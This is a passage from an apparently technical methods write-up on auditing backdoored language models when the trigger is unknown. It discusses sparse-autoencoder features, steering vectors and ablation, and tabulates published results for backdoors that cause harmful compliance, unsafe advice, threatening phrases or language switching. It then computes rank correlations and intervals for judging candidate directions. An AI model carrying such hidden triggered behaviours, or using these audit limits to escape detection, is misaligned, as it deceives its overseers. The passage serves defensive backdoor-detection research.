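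*LLM Forensics* comes close to testing this situation. It trained sparse autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger. One resulting feature switched 91% of clean prompts to French, and another switched 93% to German. But the experiment could not show whether these features carried the trigger's signal, because running the model through the autoencoders had already cut the triggered rates to 16% and 0% before any ablation. The paper counts an ablation only if the rate without it is at least 50%. The test was also only partly blind, because the paper still used triggered prompts to score how well features detect the trigger.

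Adding a correct direction can also fail to produce the behaviour. In the same paper, removing features for the German trigger at one layer lowered the German rate from 92% to 0%, but adding such features one at a time almost never produced German. The researchers suggest that the model had seen too little German for one direction to produce it. An auditor who accepted only features that produced the behaviour when added would have discarded these.

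An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports vectors that increased the intended behaviour on average but pushed 29% to 43% of samples the other way. The auditor should report how many clean prompts moved each way, as well as the average.

### Predicting the missing scores

On model organisms, the evaluator can compute both kinds of measure and check whether the ones available to an auditor predict the others. The existing evidence is mixed and concerns adding directions, not ablating backdoors. In Braun's experiments, agreement between activation differences predicted successful steering. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and the size of the average difference between positive and negative examples.

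Mahmoud and colleagues tested two directions on several backdoors, a difference of means from one backdoor and a probe direction for misaligned behaviour. Their published results allow a small test for backdoors. An auditor without the trigger could measure how often adding a direction causes the bad behaviour, but not how far subtracting it lowers the attack success rate.

| Backdoor | Mean difference: behaviour caused | Mean difference: fall in ASR | Probe: behaviour caused | Probe: fall in ASR |
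|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 89.9% | 79.8% | 41% | 44% |
| Country-based unsafe advice | 67.7% | 39.4% | 99% | 38.4% |
| Fixed threatening phrase | 99% | 62% | 51% | 15% |
| Refusal | 26% | 77% | 46% | 4% |
| Sentiment, adapter | 61% | 0% | 100% | 3.8% |
| Sentiment, weight edit | 20% | 1.9% | 100% | 1% |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the backdoors on the two measures. If d is the difference between a backdoor's two ranks and n is the number of backdoors, then without ties

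ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For the mean difference, the squared rank differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210, or 0.43. Causing the behaviour more often therefore tended to go with a larger fall in ASR. For the probe, the correlation is −0.75 after allowing for the tie, so causing the behaviour more often tended to go with a smaller fall.

Six backdoors are far too few to trust either number. If the order were random, a correlation of at least 0.43 would appear about 21% of the time. Leaving out the refusal backdoor raises it to 0.80, and leaving out harmful compliance lowers it to 0.20. An approximate 95% interval comes from

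arctanh ρ ± 1.96 √(1.06 / (n − 3))

after converting both ends back with tanh. For the same correlation of 0.43, the intervals are:

| Number of organisms | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.61 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.07 to 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.25 to 0.58 |

These intervals assume that the organisms are independent. Thirty retrained copies of one backdoor would give much less information than thirty different backdoors, and the table above already includes the same sentiment behaviour twice.

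An auditor usually has to choose between candidates in a single model, so the evaluator should also compute the correlation across candidates within each organism. For Mahmoud and colleagues' five shared features, the rank correlation between induced behaviour and reduction in ASR is 0.9 for the refusal backdoor and −0.7 for unsafe advice. In the refusal model, the feature that caused the most refusals when added (39%) also lowered the ASR most when subtracted (100%), so choosing by induced behaviour would have picked the best feature. In the unsafe-advice model, it would have picked nearly the worst, because the feature that caused the advice most often (78%) lowered the ASR by only 14%. The feature that lowered it most (81%) never caused the advice.

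With enough organisms, a success rate is more useful to an auditor than a correlation. The evaluator can count how many of the held-out candidates that pass the auditor's rule also have a removed share of at least 0.8. If 18 of 24 did, an auditor whose candidate passes the same rule could quote a rate of 75%, with an interval of 55% to 88%. The rate would apply only to suspect models that resemble the organisms and contain a backdoor.
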